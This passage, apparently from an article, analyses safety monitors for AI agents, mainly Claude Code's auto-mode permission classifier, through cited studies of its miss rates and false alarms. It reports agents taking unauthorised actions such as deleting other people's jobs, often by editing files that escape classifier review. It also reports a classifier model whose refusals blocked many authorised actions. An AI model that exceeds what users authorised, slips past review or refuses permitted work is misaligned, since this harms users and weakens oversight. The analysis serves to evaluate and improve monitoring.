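The calculation applies the same decision rule, with the base rate included. In one set of trials, 14% of attempts failed, so there were about 6.3 successes for every failure. If one reset has a cost of 1, stopping a doomed attempt immediately would save 0.23, because the robot would otherwise continue until time ran out. Stopping a good attempt would cost about 1.24, for the reset and the repeated work. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.23 / (6.3 × 1.24), or about 2.9%. The real monitor's break-even rate was only about 1%, because it missed some failures and caught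 others late, and so saved only about 0.08 per failure.

When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise the total cost, the alarm never sounded in the final test for five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, so the best setting for those five was in effect "off". Having the robot make a short recovery movement instead of a full reset cut the net loss by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor showed a clear net benefit in the main trials.

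All of this happened in simulation, and every failure was a robot running out of time, so a missed failure did less harm than a false alarm. In a coding agent, a false alarm does less harm, because a retry takes seconds and a deleted database may take weeks to rebuild. A classifier whose blocks are mostly false can therefore still be worth having, while a robot monitor with a much higher PPV may not be.

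### A harder test

Independent researchers got a much worse result for auto mode. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as deleting old files, cancelling jobs on a shared computer and restarting services. Many of the requests were deliberately vague. A user might ask the agent to clean up "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers, where some of the jobs belonged to other people. The agent took 253 actions that changed something:

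| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond what the user had authorised | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorised | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised actions and 19.8% of the authorised ones, so a block gave almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action. The PPV was 55%, much higher than the 17% calculated from Anthropic's figures, but 56% of the actions were unauthorised, so blocking actions at random would have given about the same PPV.

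Some of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that listed the items instead. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review, and 51 of the 115 misses happened this way. Among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The unreviewed edits therefore account for only about 11 points of the 64-point gap.

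The base rate of dangerous actions was 56% in this test and is perhaps 0.1% in ordinary work. That difference can't explain the higher miss rate, which is calculated only from dangerous actions, but it does affect the share of alarms that are correct (the PPV). With the test's hit rate and false-positive rate, a base rate of 0.1% would give a PPV of about 0.1%, no better than asking about every action.

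Most of the gap must come from the mix of tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had recognised as going too far. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with nearly identical names. They say their test represents a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. The miss rate for a real developer depends on how often each kind of case comes up. The classifier would miss about 23% of dangerous actions if a tenth of them resembled those in the new test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, and about 49% if the split were even.

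The test is limited because it used one model, ran each task once, and relied on an AI model to judge whether each action was authorised. A human checker agreed with the AI judge in 44 of 50 cases.

### Rules that nobody had stated

In a follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest why the classifier did so badly. They ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones.

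Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, when the user hadn't specified whose files to delete. No threshold can separate these actions from authorised ones, because the evidence doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them.

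Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing rules, and gave the classifiers the same actions again:

| | Missed, original request | Missed, rules stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

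Both kinds of error fell, as expected when d′ rises. For Claude Code, d′ rose from about zero to about 3.5. The counts are small and the classifier is inconsistent. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, but the improvement is far larger than that variation.

Using a stronger model as the classifier was less successful. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 among 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, so the miss count alone overstates how good the classifier was.

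Stating the rules also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs with the rules included, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action, so the base rate in these tasks fell to zero or close to it. However, the researchers had taken the rules from the answer key, and a real user may miss some rules or state them incorrectly.

### The default in December 2026

Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to everyone on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in an edition checked on 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The 97% approval rate was therefore measured when prompts were far more common than they are for a new user now.

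Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes some exceptions. Automated runs with nobody present normally start in manual mode, and the program then refuses any action that would need approval unless somebody has allowed it in advance. Organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law also start in manual mode. Users can still choose the old prompts, and the bypass remains available unless an administrator forbids it. Auto mode suspends the broadest standing rules, such as permission to run any Python program, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

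Fewer alarms now reach a person. Vorwerck (2026) reports for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could explain it. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, they would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session sent only 26 actions to the classifier.

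With fewer prompts, developers depend more on the classifier to catch dangerous actions. At the assumed base rate, about 1 in 5,900 of the actions it allows is dangerous, so trusting any single one is reasonable. But an agent that sends 1,000 actions to the classifier overnight would attempt one dangerous action a night on average, and the classifier would miss one about every six nights. If dangerous actions were a hundred times rarer, it would miss one about every 600 nights. Developers can't easily tell which base rate is closer to the one in their own work.

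Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action by hand when the agent can change the company's production systems. The testers' results are a poor guide to how well he reviews these actions, because he has chosen to check only in a few situations where a mistake would be serious, and the systems at risk are his own company's. Many developers seem to want such prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous.
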